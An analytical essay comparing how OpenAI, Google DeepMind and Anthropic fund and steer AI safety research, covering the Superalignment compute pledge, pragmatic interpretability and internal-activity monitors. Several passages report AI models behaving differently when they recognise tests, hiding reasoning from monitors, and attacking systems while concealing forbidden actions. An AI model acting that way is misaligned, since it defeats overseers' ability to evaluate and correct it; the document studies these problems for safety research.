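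The second line protects against a failure of the first, but both rest on the same assumptions about future AI. If each line had an independent 30% chance of failing when those assumptions hold, the risk of both failing would be 9%. A 20% chance that the assumptions are wrong, in which case both lines would fail, would raise that risk to 27%. Google DeepMind may reasonably leave other assumptions to other groups, as long as someone funds those groups.

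### OpenAI's 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. It promised the team, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date". This was a fixed amount, so if OpenAI's computing power later quadrupled, the team's share would fall to 5%.

The pledge's wording also made it hard to enforce. Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never learned how OpenAI would count the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year.

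About six anonymous sources told Kahn that the team never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and its leaders routinely refused the team's requests for more between budgets. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. When Leike left in May 2024, he said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then disbanded the team less than a year after the pledge, when it had about 25 members left.

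A later *New Yorker* report, summarized by Tech Brew, put the team's share of computing power at 1 to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. If that is a share of everything OpenAI had at the time, 2% would equal the promised amount only if OpenAI's total had grown at least tenfold in ten months. Both reports rely on insiders, some of whom may be the same people, but OpenAI has published no accounting to compare them with.

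Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then lost influence, but one said it had existed from the start. On either account, the pledge did not protect the team's budget from competing demands inside the company, which is what a fixed share is meant to do. A stronger pledge would state the amount in chip-hours, specify the type of chip, set a schedule and require somebody outside the team to publish quarterly figures.

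Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its wider research division. This could bring them closer to the models the company is building, but without a separate budget it is harder to tell how much safety work continues. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company would put more weight on testing models under development than on theories about future ones.

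Arb Research found that by 2025 OpenAI had several safety teams but no named successor to Superalignment and no public alignment agenda. It also quotes Altman as saying that researchers work on whatever they are going to work on. If so, researchers largely choose the topics, and executives decide which topics get enough computing power. In the *New Yorker* report, Altman promised only that OpenAI would keep running "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

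### Google DeepMind's two-week rule

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained why it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* proposes judging research by "proxy tasks", which are measurable problems on today's models that stand in for a problem expected on future ones. One example is finding a goal that someone has hidden in a model. A task qualifies only if success on it would make researchers more confident of reaching the real aim, and drug researchers judge surrogate endpoints in the same way.

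The team had learned this from its work on sparse autoencoders, tools that split a network's internal activity into many parts, each ideally representing one concept. In 2024 it mostly measured how accurately those parts could be recombined into the original activity. The accuracy improved, but nobody could say how much the improvement mattered. The team learned more from practical tasks. For example, it had expected classifiers built with sparse autoencoders to handle unfamiliar data better, but they mostly did not. The team scaled back the work, though it still considered the tool useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

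Google DeepMind aims to learn within two weeks whether an exploratory project's direction is promising, and to drop it if there are no "signs of life". If researchers still have no proxy task by then, it advises them to extend the deadline at most once, and ideally to discuss the decision with someone outside the project. This is the closest thing to a kill criterion in the documents discussed here.

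The rule is easier to satisfy than it looks, because a team may choose its proxy task after exploring. If a team tries ten tasks and each has a 10% chance of giving a good result by luck, the team has a 65% chance of getting at least one. A strict deadline would also stop some good projects. Jack Lindsey, who leads an interpretability team at Anthropic, supervised a project that spent a month or two without a clear goal before finding a pattern in a model's activity that corresponds to its role as an assistant. Google DeepMind accepts that Lindsey's team can follow looser rules because that team has good judgement and early access to new models.

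### Anthropic's interpretability decision

Anthropic had been the best-known advocate of the more ambitious aim. Amodei, its chief executive, once described the "tantalizing possibility" of understanding how AI systems work before they become overwhelmingly powerful. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes the hope as reading a network the way people read a computer program. One obstacle is that a single neuron contributes to several unrelated features. Another is that some connections between features look meaningful but do nothing useful. The paper studies these connections in a one-layer model, which suggests how far the method is from explaining a leading model.

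In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its priorities over the past year toward research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while tools that translate internal activity into text have made more progress. Anthropic already uses such tools in production monitors, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defense.

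One reason for the change is that developers may soon learn less from reading what a model writes. Lindsey cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

This makes tools that read a model's internal activity more valuable even if they don't improve. Suppose a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning catches 80% of dangerous actions, and an internal monitor catches half of the rest. The internal monitor then adds 10 percentage points. If the first monitor's rate falls to 40% and the internal monitor still catches half of the rest, it adds 30 points.

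Another reason is that developers need to explain models' past bad behavior. Models have attacked real people and systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, as in the AISI incident described in the previous section. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" and what in its situation influenced it. Anthropic also wants to predict how training will affect a model's later behavior.

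These are good reasons to want interpretability tools, but weaker evidence that the tools work. Karvonen and colleagues found that three such tools were no more useful than the conversation itself for predicting a model's unplanned behavior. Using the tools in production should provide better evidence, though mostly about false alarms, because staff can investigate a warning more easily than they can find a case the tools missed.

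Lindsey says the team will continue basic research into how models think and how they generalize from their training, including through descriptions at a higher level than individual components. Anthropic researchers published the one-layer study in August, after the shift had begun, so some work on the original aim continued at least until then.

### Is 18 months too short?

Most of the published objections predate Lindsey's post and respond to Google DeepMind's similar move. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one researcher argued that major discoveries usually come from curiosity and that planning for impact steers people away from them, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, let alone within ten years. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from modest improvements, which could greatly reduce the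 risk from AI without anyone fully understanding intelligence. Neither argument is conclusive, because Newton and Darwin are examples chosen for their success, and nobody has counted how many modest improvements led nowhere.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 forum post, objects that practical tests gradually displace research aimed at understanding models. Interpretability methods take more resources than reading a model's output, so if both have to compete on the same task, only research that improves the score survives. The post also criticizes tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, because nobody can trace which part of the activity produced a given explanation, and the tool may invent the thoughts it reports. This is a serious problem if the tool is used for monitoring, since a convincing but false explanation could mislead people investigating an incident.

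Much of the disagreement stems from different views of how quickly research loses its value. Suppose a long project has a 10% chance of producing 1,000 units of value in five years, and a short one has a 50% chance of producing 100 units in one year. The long project has twice the expected value, 100 against 50. But if there is a 30% chance each year that results arriving later will no longer matter, the expected values fall to about 17 for the long project and 35 for the short one. The two are equal when the yearly chance is about 16%. A team that expects dangerous systems soon should therefore choose differently from one that expects them in 20 years, even if they agree about everything else.

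The best example in favor of a short horizon comes from Lindsey's own team. Anthropic's alignment tests had found no misaligned behavior in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model was good at recognizing tests. When the team weakened the model's internal representation of being tested, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%. According to Google DeepMind, the successful method needed only one pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better despite years of work on them. The team got a useful result without fully explaining the model, though one success can't show how often such projects work.

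The same example is also a reason to give the two teams' agreement less weight than two independent judgements. Google DeepMind used it to introduce its argument, and Lindsey contributed to the comparison of the two teams' methods. Google DeepMind called full reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and argued only that an additional researcher would do more good elsewhere. But if every team follows that advice, almost no one may be left working on full reverse-engineering. An outside funder could keep some of that work going cheaply, because studies of very small models don't require access to a company's strongest systems.

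### The decisions compared

"None found" in the table marks information that does not appear to be public.

| | Anthropic's Core Views, 2023 | OpenAI's pledge, 2023 | Google DeepMind's technical approach, 2025 | Google DeepMind's interpretability team, 2025 | Anthropic's interpretability team, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget share | None found | 20% of computing power secured by July 2023 | None found | None found | None found |
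| Review date | None found | None found, but a four-year limit | None found | About two weeks into an exploratory project | None found, but a horizon of up to 18 months |
| Stopping criterion fixed in advance | None found | None found | None found | No signs of life, or no proxy task after one extension | None found |
| Named decision-maker | None found | Team leaders, but not who controlled the computing power | None found | The team as a group | The team, with Lindsey announcing the change |
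| Published result | Many papers, but no review by scenario found | No accounting found | No review of the whole approach found | Negative results for sparse autoencoders | Too early |
| Closest company method | Portfolio divided by premise | Fixed budget share | Parallel projects | Stage gates with kill criteria | Moving resources between time horizons |
| Does it draw the comparison? | Speaks of a portfolio, but names no company method | None found | None found | Mentions a portfolio and bets, but names no company method | None found |

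In February 2026, Anthropic set itself a deadline of January 1, 2027 to build an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty program, which rewards people for finding such weaknesses. Anthropic said in advance that it had "moderate confidence" of succeeding. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company finished the project on October 6, after comparing its automated system with bounties run between April and September.

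This project had a deadline, a forecast and a competitor to measure against, all of which a gate review needs. But Anthropic judged its own success, and it could meet the goal without choosing between research agendas. The published goal also included no conditions for stopping.

Outsiders still know very little about how AI companies divide money among safety research agendas. Arb Research estimated in 2025 that safety teams made up less than 5% of staff at each of five large AI developers, but that estimate covers safety as a whole, without a breakdown by agenda. Coefficient Giving, by contrast, publishes individual grants. A company could publish the rough share of staff and computing power each agenda receives, along with the forecasts it made when it set those shares, without revealing its secrets.

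For the interpretability decision, such a forecast could state how many incidents the internal monitors should catch that other monitors miss, and at what rate of false alarms. If Anthropic published those numbers now, outsiders could check when the 18 months end in June 2028 whether the monitors had performed as well as it expected.
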